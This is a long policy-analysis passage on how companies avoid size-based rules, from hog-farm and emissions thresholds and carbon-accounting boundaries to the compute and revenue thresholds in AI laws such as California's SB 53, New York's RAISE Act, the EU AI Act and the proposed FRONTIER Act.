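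These results are preliminary. As of August 2026, Shapiro's website still listed the project as work in progress and offered only the slides, which describe the results on alternative policies as "forthcoming". The implied price of emitting a ton of volatile organic compounds is about $1,000 on one slide, with a question mark, and $1,822 on another.

### New entrants and existing plants

Among new hog farms the avoidance rate was 10.5 percent. In the abstract of their published article, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), Sneeringer and Key attribute avoidance "primarily" to farms that entered just below the threshold. A farmer can build two barns instead of three when planning a farm, but gains little by emptying one after all three are built.

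Existing farms may respond by growing more slowly. In the 2010 draft, farms in Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri and North Carolina grew 23 to 28 percent less than farms elsewhere, after allowing for earlier trends. But the comparison is partly circular, because Sneeringer and Key chose those four states based on the bunching that appeared there after 2003. Nene (2013), using data from the ten leading hog states, found that stricter size-based rules reduced the number of large farms and had a limited effect on small ones.

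California's carbon market shows a similar difference between old and new firms. Firms there have to pay for their greenhouse gases if they emit more than the equivalent of 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) uses the state's emissions reports for 2008 to 2021. The share of firms below the threshold jumped by more than 10 percentage points between 2011 and 2012, as the programme began, and reached half in 2020. Firms clustered just below 25,000 tons in 2013 but not in 2011, and the cluster disappears when the comparison includes only firms that were already present in 2011. Oumarou attributes this to existing firms finding it too expensive to replace the technology they started with.

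This evidence is weaker than the hog study's. Oumarou's formal test detects a break at the threshold in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021, but not in 2013, the year the chart shows the cluster. A firm that is new to the data may also be an existing firm that, for example, has only just started to report, and a change in which firms report could produce a similar cluster.

Oumarou also estimates how much productivity would rise if California abolished the exemption and kept total emissions the same. The estimate is 0.2 percent in the abstract and 0.02 percent in the main text. In the model behind the estimate, the top fifth of emitters produce 44 percent of emissions, compared with 92 percent in the data, so neither figure deserves much weight.

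### No pile-up in Colorado

From about 2011, Colorado's air regulator let facilities that emitted less than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year obtain a permit without showing that they would keep the local air within a federal one-hour standard. Employees exposed the practice in 2020, and the state announced in April 2021 that it had revoked the exemption. Xiao (2023), in *Three Essays on Air Pollution Regulation*, found no sign that facilities responded to the exemption in the national emissions inventories for 2008, 2011, 2014 and 2017.

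Xiao expected small facilities to let their emissions rise towards 40 tons once the exemption made polluting cheaper for them. Bunching just below 40 tons would therefore have meant more pollution, unlike bunching caused by larger plants cutting back. But the distribution was generally smooth in every year, and if anything, more facilities emitted between 10 and 40 tons in 2008, before the exemption existed. A formal test found no break at 40 tons before or after the change.

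Xiao then compared Colorado's counties with those in all other states, and separately with those in Texas, Wyoming and North Dakota, which also produce shale oil and gas. Neither comparison found a statistically significant change in the share of facilities below 40 tons or in those facilities' share of emissions. Xiao's standard errors for the comparison with all other states give a 95 percent range for the share of facilities from a fall of about 1 percent to a rise of 6 percent, which rules out a large shift. The range for their share of emissions, from a fall of 24 percent to a rise of 78 percent, is too wide to rule out a substantial response.

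The exemption may have been worth too little, as Xiao suggests, since it spared owners only one demonstration. Most facilities were also far below the threshold, and three-quarters of those in Colorado emitted less than about 6.4 tons. Xiao could not test whether companies had moved emissions between their own plants, because the parent company was known for only 69 of 15,284 Colorado records.

The inventory may also be the wrong data to use, because it contains official estimates of what facilities emitted, while Colorado's regulator relied on applicants' own predictions of their emissions.

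### Potential and actual emissions

In the permit data that Ozaltun and colleagues collected, plants near the major-source line emit only about a fifth of their potential emissions. If the same were true in Colorado, a facility with a permit for 39 tons would appear in the inventory at about 8 tons, so a cluster of permits just below 40 tons would not show up as a cluster there in the inventory.

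The difference between potential and actual emissions also limits what we can learn from permits clustering just below a threshold. Suppose a plant has the potential to emit 120 tons but actually emits 24, and its owner wants to bring the potential figure below 100.

| What the owner does | Potential on the permit | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a limit on operating hours that the plant never reaches | 99 | 24 |
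| Installs a filter that cuts emissions by a sixth | about 99 | 20 |
| Divides the plant between two permits | 60 and 60 | 24 in total |
| Understates the plant's potential | 99, though really 120 | 24 |

The hours limit, the filter and the false figure each add one plant to the cluster just below the threshold, though only the filter makes the air cleaner. Splitting the plant doesn't add to the cluster, because 60 tons is well below the 100-ton threshold. A bunching study detects splitting only when the owner stays as close to the threshold as ITC did with its 24.9 tons.

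Comparing actual with potential emissions can help show whether plants shrank or their owners changed only the paperwork. If a plant that emits 24 tons lowers its potential emissions on paper from 120 tons to 99, its actual emissions rise from 20 to 24 percent of potential. Paperwork changes would therefore raise this share just below the line. Ozaltun and colleagues plot the share for plants within 20 tons of the line, and it stays between about 18 and 22 percent. That doesn't rule out paperwork changes, because even if a third of the plants just below the line had only accepted a limit they never reached, the average there would be about 21 percent. The researchers conclude in their slides that many large firms "shrink to avoid regulation", but so far the evidence of shrinking concerns the firms' potential emissions.

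For farms, the equivalent problem is counting animals. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025), a field study of manure spreading in Wisconsin, notes that farms report their own permitted animal counts. It suggests estimating barn sizes by remote sensing to identify farms that probably hold more animals than they report. A bunching study cannot find such farms if their owners give the census the same false number.

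### Whether total harm rose

Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, linked records of Iowa's livestock farms to data from downstream pollution monitors for 2000 to 2012. After the 2003 rules, ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of large hog farms. The fall was greatest in months of heavy rain, which suggests fewer spills and less run-off from fields. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen improved little or not at all.

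Meanwhile, pollution rose downstream of mid-sized hog farms, which were exempt and becoming more numerous relative to large ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that the rules had little discernible effect on water quality overall. Their earlier working paper, *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality* (2024), reached the same conclusion but found slightly larger gains near the large farms. In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen says the rules gave smaller and mid-sized operations an incentive to enter the industry below the cutoff.

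Pollution from new exempt farms counts against the rules only to the extent that the rules caused those farms to open. Suppose the rules remove 1 unit of water pollution from each of 100 large farms, and 25 new exempt farms release 4 units each. Total pollution is unchanged. But if 15 of the new farms would have opened anyway, the rules caused only 40 of the 100 new units, and pollution is 60 units lower than it would have been without the rules.

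Some of the growth was probably a response, since Iowa is one of the states where bunching appeared after 2003. But Sneeringer and Key's lower estimate was about 153 avoiding farms nationwide, and so few seem unlikely to have cancelled the gains across Iowa. Either many more farms chose sizes well below the line, where a bunching study would not detect them, or part of the growth had other causes.

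Separate evidence links exempt farms to water pollution. Palandri (2025), in *Chronic and Acute Water contamination from Animal Feeding Operations*, found that each additional livestock operation in an Iowa drainage area raised phosphorus downstream by 6 percent and reactive nitrogen by 1.6 percent. The effects grew with herd size, but Palandri also detected them from farms below the federal threshold. France recently raised its own threshold for pigs from 2,000 animals to 3,000.

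The maximum harm that avoidance can add also depends on how much of the total comes from firms near or below the threshold. In California's carbon market, exempt firms produced an average of 1.12 percent of all reported emissions. In Xiao's data, facilities that emitted less than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides produced 49 percent of facility emissions of these gases in the average US county. A national exemption at that level would therefore exclude a lot of pollution even if no owner changed anything to qualify.

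## Whose emissions are they when ownership or location changes?

A company can lower the pollution it reports by changing which operations it counts as its own. This matters most in corporate carbon accounts, where the unit is the company. Many companies draw up these accounts under the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a voluntary standard whose current version dates from 2004. The Protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is direct emissions, such as the exhaust from a company's own boilers and trucks. Scope 2 is emissions from the energy it buys, and scope 3 is all other emissions in its value chain, including those from its suppliers and investments. The standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but leaves scope 3 optional.

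Before a company adds up its emissions, it has to set its organisational boundary, which determines which boilers and trucks count as its own. EPA's *Determine Organizational Boundaries* describes the three methods the Protocol allows.

- Under equity share, a company counts a part of each operation's emissions equal to its economic interest, which is usually the percentage it owns.
- Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, and none from the rest. It can have this control with less than half of the equity.
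- Under operational control, it counts all the emissions of any operation where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies. This is generally the company that runs the site.

Suppose a joint venture emits 100 tons a year. Company A owns 60 percent and has financial control. Company B owns 40 percent and operates the plant. The table shows each company's reported direct emissions in brackets, along with their sum.

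| | B: equity share (40) | B: financial control (0) | B: operational control (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: equity share (60) | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| A: financial control (100) | 140 | 100 | 200 |
| A: operational control (0) | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The total is right whenever both companies use the same method. If A chooses operational control and B chooses financial control, neither reports any of the 100 tons as direct emissions, and both have followed the standard. If they swap methods, both report all of it. (The example needs A to have financial control alone. Partners who share it each count their equity share under that method, so B would report 40 tons instead of none.)

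The missing tons belong in scope 3 as investments, 60 for A and 40 for B. But a company that follows only the 2004 standard can omit scope 3.

A company also has to use the same method for all its holdings, which limits gaming. If A operates a second venture that emits 300 tons, and another partner controls that venture financially, choosing operational control removes 100 tons from A's account but adds 300. A company gains much from the choice only if its holdings are mostly ventures it controls financially but doesn't operate, or mostly the reverse.

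Partners probably often use different methods. Among about 7,230 companies that disclosed publicly through the non-profit CDP in 2023, 68 percent used operational control, 23 percent financial control and 2 percent equity share, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #5* (2025). These figures don't show how many companies chose the method that gave the lowest total. The EPA notes that operational control often covers the most assets, so its popularity is weak evidence of gaming.

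### The argument over keeping a choice

The Protocol's governing bodies have been revising the 2004 standard since 2024. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress report from December, proposes to drop equity share, partly because few companies use it. Under the proposal, companies "should" use financial control, newly defined to cover whatever they consolidate in their financial statements. They "may" use operational control instead, but would have to explain why, and the explanation should compare the two boundaries.

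In a survey of 33 members of the technical working group in early 2025, 94 percent supported dropping equity share and nobody opposed it. Eighty-two percent supported keeping a choice between the other two methods, but one member objected strongly that companies misuse the choice to understate their emissions. The GHG Protocol secretariat also listed this risk as a drawback.

One reason to allow a choice of method is compatibility, since some disclosure programmes prescribe a method and others leave it open. Another is disagreement about who is responsible. In the example, B runs the plant every day and has the best data on it, but A may be the one that can pay for cleaner equipment. A single method could reflect only one of these considerations.

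By November 2025, 86 percent of the working group supported the whole package. A smaller share, 68 percent, supported keeping operational control as a separate option, and 16 percent strongly opposed it (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #11*, 2025). One commenter asked for wording that would make companies justify any departure from financial control, so that the option would not become a loophole.

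The proposal would make the gap in the joint venture more visible without closing it. If both partners follow the recommendation, A reports 100 tons and B reports none, though B should separately disclose the 100 tons it operates if its account would otherwise be incomplete. If A chooses operational control and B financial control, neither reports any direct emissions from the venture. However, A would have to give its reasons, and the proposal would require both to report scope 3 emissions. A company could still omit up to 5 percent of its required scope 3 emissions, so A could leave out its 60 tons if its scope 3 total was at least 1,200 tons and it omitted nothing else.

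The draft definition of operational control is harder to avoid by contract than the current one. It covers the "power or practical ability" to direct an operation's policies or daily activities, regardless of formal authority. If several parties are involved, the one with the greatest power counts as the operator, so every operation should have an operator.

The treatment of leased assets is still unsettled. Under financial control, a company that sells its trucks and rents them back on an operating lease can move their emissions from scope 1 to scope 3 without changing how it uses them. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026) records that a member raised this kind of switch in July 2026 and that others worried that scope 3 gets less scrutiny. In an indicative poll of 42 members, 13 wanted leased assets to follow the balance sheet, 9 wanted them to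 follow the right to use the asset, 12 wanted the treatment to depend on the company's chosen boundary, and 8 abstained.

Companies will have to wait for an answer. Under the schedule in the December report, a public draft was due in mid-2026 and a final standard by the end of 2027. On 29 July 2026, the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with the corporate standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Consultation on the joint standard is now due in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028.

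### Restating the past after a sale

Selling a plant removes its emissions from the seller's account under all three methods. Suppose a company has one plant that emits 60 tons a year and another that emits 40, and sells the second. Its total falls from 100 tons to 60, an apparent cut of 40 percent, but the two plants still emit 100 tons. To correct this, the seller also removes the sold plant from its past totals, compares 60 tons with 60, and reports no change. The buyer adds 40 tons to its past totals so that it does not appear to have increased its emissions.

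American Electric Power (AEP), an Ohio utility, sold the Gavin coal plant in 2017, and its reported carbon dioxide emissions fell that year by 21 million metric tons, or 23 percent. AEP did not restate its emissions for earlier years to exclude the plant, and it told investors that it had cut emissions by 65 percent between 2000 and 2019. Storrow (2021), in *‘Unrig the data.’ How utilities embellish carbon cuts*, calculated that restating them, the usual practice, would have given a cut of 55 percent. Gavin went on burning coal under its new owners, and only six US power plants emitted more carbon dioxide from 2017 to 2019.

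The sold plants seem to explain less than half of that ten-point difference. By Storrow's count, including Gavin and the other plants AEP had sold raised its total for 2000 by 11 percent. Without them, the 65 percent cut becomes about 61 percent. Some of the rest may come from two coal plants that belong to Ohio Valley Electric, a cooperative with eight owners. AEP held the largest stake, 43 percent, but listed its share of the emissions in an appendix as purchased power and left it out when calculating the 65 percent cut. This is close to the joint-venture problem. Equity-share accounting would have added just under 5 million tons to AEP's total for 2019.

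AEP's spokesperson replied that investors should see every step the company had taken to reduce its climate risk, and that most of the reductions came from investments and plant closures. She was right about risk, because an investor who fears a future carbon tax wants to know what AEP owns now, and selling Gavin did reduce that exposure. But the same figure is misleading as a measure of how much AEP had cleaned up, and Storrow found no explanation of the method in the company's reports. AEP also had an ordinary business reason to sell, since wholesale power prices had been falling for some time. With restated figures, its emissions fell by 52 percent between 2005 and 2019, the largest drop among the five biggest emitters in the US power industry.

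The Protocol recommends restating the base year after a significant structural change, but it does not define "significant". Southern Company, another large utility, said it might consider restating after a change of more than 10 percent of its emissions. It did not restate after selling its subsidiary Gulf Power in 2019, so its reported emissions cut was 48 percent instead of 44 percent. A company could avoid a cutoff like this by selling three plants in separate deals, each worth 9 percent of its emissions, unless it had to add the sales together.

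Vistra's example shows that restating past emissions after an acquisition is practical. When it bought the coal-heavy utility Dynegy in 2018, it added the past emissions of Dynegy's plants to its own. But it chose a flattering base year, reporting a 39 percent cut since 2010 when the cut since 2005 was 34 percent.

### Who buys polluting plants, and why owners sell

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) looked for the same pattern across US industry. They matched 888 sales between 2000 and 2020, covering 1,105 plants, to the toxic releases that plants report to the EPA. They compared the sold plants with unsold ones, including plants in the same industry and state.

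Pollution did not fall after the sales, and the new owners did no more than the old ones to prevent or treat it. Total pollution across all the buyers' and sellers' plants also stayed about the same, so neither side was cleaning up elsewhere. Duchin and colleagues calculate that their tests could have detected a change of 2 to 3 percent of a standard deviation, but the data are so uneven that a modest improvement at ordinary plants could have gone unnoticed. The average release of a chemical from a plant is 16,893 pounds a year, while the median is 483.

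The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers, though the differences were moderate. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating. They were also more likely to be headquartered in a Republican county. Many already supplied the seller, bought from it or shared a joint venture with it.

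The sellers' environmental ratings rose by about 27 percent of a standard deviation. Their chance of facing an EPA enforcement action fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, though owning fewer polluting plants would lower that chance anyway. Their stock returns around the announcement were 3 to 4 percentage points higher when the plant sold was in the dirtiest quarter of plants rather than the cleanest.

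An ordinary sale would also leave a plant's pollution unchanged, so unchanged pollution alone does not prove greenwashing. Duchin and colleagues therefore tested several commercial explanations for the sales. If the plants had been obsolete, they should have grown less productive or closed sooner than others, but they did neither. If the sellers had needed money for cleaner factories, new plants should have followed, but none did. The buyers were also less likely to default than the sellers, so they were not failing firms that could use bankruptcy to escape environmental claims.

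A publicly known environmental incident, such as a fine or a pollution scandal, raised the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant by 1.3 percentage points, nearly doubling it. The most useful comparison is with 41,001 sales of assets that released no reportable toxic chemicals. Incidents were not linked to these sales. Ratings and enforcement did not improve after them, and the sellers did not start to talk more about the environment.

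This is good evidence that environmental pressure affects which plants companies sell and when, but it does not show that greenwashing motivated most of the 888 sales. Environmental incidents occurred in only about 4 percent of the company-years in the sample, so most sales probably had other causes. Even a sale that follows an incident can make commercial sense, because a plant is worth more to an owner who will face fewer complaints about it. Selling to an existing trading partner can also make commercial sense, because the partner knows the plant and can price it with more confidence, but the partner can also keep supplying the seller. In *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Qiping Xu, one of the researchers, stresses this continued supply and calls the new boundary "cosmetic", while accepting that the sales are legal.

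After companies sold polluting plants, they were considerably more likely to emphasise improvements in their environmental policies on calls with investors, and this is the strongest basis for the charge of greenwashing. Duchin and colleagues suggest that regulators and rating agencies should also count pollution from suppliers and partners. This would catch a seller that still buys the plant's output, but not one that has left the business.

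### Moving pollution within one company

If emissions are added up by company, selling a plant lowers the seller's total even if the plant pollutes as much as before. AI rules that apply to whole developers could have the same weakness. Company totals do still include emissions that move between two plants with the same owner, while rules for single plants or counties can miss that move. The Clean Air Act is strictest in nonattainment counties, so a company with plants in several counties has a reason to move production to those with looser rules, a shift economists call leakage.

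*Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson 2019) found that when an average plant came under rules on particulates (fine dust and soot), air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants rose by 11 percent. An earlier working paper of the same title (Gibson 2016) put the rise at 13 percent and calculated that it cancelled 57 percent of the company's reductions. A small percentage rise can cancel so much because it applies to many plants. For example, if a company cuts 20 tons at one regulated plant and has four unregulated plants that emit 22 tons each, a 13 percent rise at those four adds about 11.4 tons, or 57 percent of the cut.

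The size of the offset is less certain than the fact that pollution moved. *Dirty and perverse* (Gibson 2014), an earlier draft of the article, found a 17 percent rise and a net increase in emissions, but the published abstract gives no figure for the offset. Some pollution also moved from air to water at the same plants. Regulated plants roughly doubled their releases into water, as one would expect if they used scrubbers that wash pollutants out of smoke and leave liquid waste.

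Soliman (2020), in *Intrafirm Leakage*, found a complete offset. The study measures emissions of volatile organic compounds from plants owned by listed companies after ozone rules reached 207 more counties in 2004. The offset could be larger than Gibson's because ozone rules are especially disruptive for manufacturers, and because Soliman also counted plants that companies opened in unregulated areas, while Gibson looked at existing plants.

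The two studies also drew the boundary of a company differently. The EPA's data often list a plant under a subsidiary instead of its ultimate parent. If a parent moves production between two subsidiaries that the data list as separate companies, the move does not show up as leakage within a company. Samy Soliman matched plants to their parents more carefully, which tends to raise the estimate. The leakage came entirely from industries whose goods are easy to transport. A cement maker, by contrast, cannot readily serve the same customers from a plant several states away.

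In *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026) followed the first nonattainment counties of the 1970s for twenty years. Employment at regulated plants fell by 26 percent and sales by 30 percent relative to plants elsewhere, and companies expanded at their unregulated plants. Curtis and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that leakage accounted for about 40 percent of the relative fall in employment.

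That 40 percent measures something different from Gibson's 57 percent. Suppose a regulated plant and an unregulated one each have 100 workers. The first shrinks to 85 and the second grows to 110, which opens a gap of 25. Growth at the second plant accounts for 10 of the 25, or 40 percent. But those 10 jobs replace two-thirds of the 15 the first plant lost. The model also includes work that went to other companies, and it covers jobs rather than pollution. If the new plant is cleaner, less pollution moves with the jobs.

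Curtis and colleagues found no rise in pollution in the unregulated counties. They suggest that a drop in pollution drifting in from the regulated counties offset the pollution from extra local production. They estimate that the rules reduced pollution-related deaths by 1.7 percent, or about 10,500 a year, after allowing for the production that moved.

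## Do AI laws regulate models, systems, training runs or companies?

An AI company might shed legal duties by selling a model, just as a company can shed emissions by selling a plant, depending on what the law attaches those duties to. California's SB 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above a compute threshold. On a literal reading, a buyer that has never trained such a model has no duties under the law for the one it buys. The seller must report safety incidents involving its own frontier models, which no longer include the one it sold.

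Few AI laws rely on a single unit. American laws usually identify a company by its model and then take the company's size into account. The company has some duties for each model and others for its practices as a whole. The EU sorts AI systems by their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models, whatever the size of the company behind them. None of the enacted laws described here uses the training run as its unit, but in California and New York the law can cover a company as soon as it begins a run, before the model exists.

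### Why the thresholds use compute

The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Legislators wanted a test that developers could apply before release. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities only once there is something to test, and the answer depends on who does the testing and how hard they try. Training compute is easier to predict. For the most common design of language model, it is roughly

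C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer would know before starting that the model will pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and stay well below the American one.

Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Suppose a chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, runs at 40 percent of that speed in practice, and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, while reaching 10<sup>25</sup> would cost $14 million. California's legislature said in its findings that it wanted to follow the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies". It added that smaller companies'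 models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how early developers can tell that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold tells developers early, but it is harder to verify because outsiders rarely see a developer's training records. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, but nobody knows the figure until the year is over.

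Compute's main weakness is that it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models without reaching it. If nobody updates the threshold, it can cover more small developers while missing a growing number of capable models.

### Uses and models in the EU

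The EU AI Act has one set of rules for systems and another for general-purpose models. It classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, regardless of size. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a recipe program built on the same model is not.

Relabelling a system is a more obvious way to game the rules than splitting it. The provider states the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a vendor might sell a hiring tool as a general document organiser. Splitting is also possible because the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, even in a sensitive area. A vendor could separate the part that copies qualifications into a table from the part that ranks applicants, and claim the exemption for the first. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which limits its use in hiring.

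A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough test: the model was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that passes this test can still be too narrow to qualify, for example if it only transcribes speech. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

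Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

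Under the European rules, a developer that stops at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations therefore can't be sure of escaping the stricter duties. In California, a developer whose largest model used 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is outside the frontier rules, however capable the model is. The European approach gives developers less reason to stop just short of the threshold, but it also gives them less certainty. Certainty for developers is one of the things California's department has to weigh.

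The guidelines also affect how many models a provider has. They count a model from the start of its large pre-training run, and treat everything the provider later does to it, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the same model. A provider therefore cannot present each fine-tuned version as a small new model. Providers also benefit, because they can carry out some duties once for all versions.

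The Act has no revenue test for these duties, although it makes some allowances for small companies. A start-up with one model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations comes under the systemic-risk rules, while a large company with ten separately trained models at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> each does not, unless the Commission designates one of them. Training those ten models took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. The rules cover company practices mainly through the voluntary code of practice, under which a provider writes one company-wide safety framework and a report for each model.

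### From a model to a company in California and New York

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, as is anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute. The status seems permanent because the law uses the words "has trained", much like the old "once in, always in" policy for hazardous air pollutants, although a developer that retires its only frontier model would have little to report.

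The next test is the company's size. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. The bill first set the figure at $100 million. Amendments intended to meet opponents' concerns raised it and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

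The test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a single frontier model would be a large developer. A laboratory that sold $300 million of services would not be one, even if it spent $3 billion of its investors' money on training.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three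 months.

The framework covers only the company's frontier models, though it looks like a duty on the whole company. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained one model with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and an unrelated one with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The first model makes the company a large frontier developer. The second is outside the framework and needs no transparency report, and SB 53 encourages but does not require the company to report incidents involving it.

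The affiliate rule combines revenue and does not mention compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a base model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another continues training it with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but neither subsidiary used 10<sup>26</sup> itself. California could argue that the two acted as one developer, but the definitions leave this unclear.

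New York's version covers this case better because the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A regulator could use those words to treat the two subsidiaries as one developer, and to do the same with two independent companies that had agreed to divide the work. Casper and colleagues define a developer with a similar aim, but their definition requires a formal partnership.

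Otherwise New York's thresholds match California's, though those in the first version did not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version combined the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a requirement that compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). At the prices in the earlier example, almost any model above 10<sup>26</sup> would also have met the cost requirement. The revenue test that replaced it is more likely to leave out laboratories that spend heavily but have little revenue.

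Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies two other differences between the states. New York exempts universities engaged in academic research, and its law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

New York also requires large developers to register with a state office and pay a share of the office's running costs. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, which should help the office find affiliates. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. A developer must renew its filing every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a frontier model changes. The office would therefore learn of a sale like the one at the start of this section, but the filing rule would not make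 the buyer a frontier developer.

The drafters mixed up the model and the developer in one place. The sanctions for operating without a registration apply to a person with a "large frontier model", a term that is not in the law's list of definitions. Elsewhere, the law uses "large" to describe the developer.

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law modelled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It includes the kind of independent audit that California dropped, which large AI companies will need every year (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*).

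### The three federal bills

Three bills in Congress would each create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to apply several definitions to the same model.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed coverage rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with requirements that depend on a developer's size (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since produced a revised bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and its thresholds may differ from the July figures below.

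The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the state laws, then divides developers by revenue and spending. A large frontier developer and its affiliates must have taken in more than $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. A licensed verification organisation would also assess whether very large developers' frameworks and risk management are adequate.

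The choice of measure affects which companies count as large. Suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model. The first is a laboratory that earned $200 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years. It is large under the FRONTIER Act but not in California or New York. The second is a retailer with $30 billion in annual revenue that spent $400 million on AI over the same period. It is large in both states but not under the FRONTIER Act. The third is a laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned $40 million. It is not large under any of the three, and a laboratory that sells almost nothing would avoid the upper tiers however much it spent.

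An earlier federal draft limited the term "frontier developer" to companies with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Under that definition, the third company would not have been covered by even the lowest tier. The July bill applies the $50 million threshold only from the second tier upwards.

The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window makes its size test harder to manipulate than California's. A company that expects $510 million in revenue this year could push a $20 million contract into January and avoid counting as large in California next year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the contract would stay in the total for three years. The bill also counts AI spending however the company treats it in its accounts or tax returns. But its definition of that spending covers development, training and evaluation, and does not mention the cost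 of running a finished model for customers. A company just over the $1 billion threshold could try to attribute more of its computing costs to serving customers.

The July bill defines affiliates less precisely than the state laws do. California counts companies under direct or indirect control, while the federal text refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the federal definition leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Congress is unlikely to intend that, and a court might not accept that reading, but the wording would be easy to fix before the bill passes.

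The regulator could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. The factors it would have to consider include progress in algorithmic efficiency, which is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold because it lets developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold in either direction. California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

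The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are newer, and their coverage rules are less clear. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the act as a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They do not say how much compute or revenue would bring a developer under the bill.

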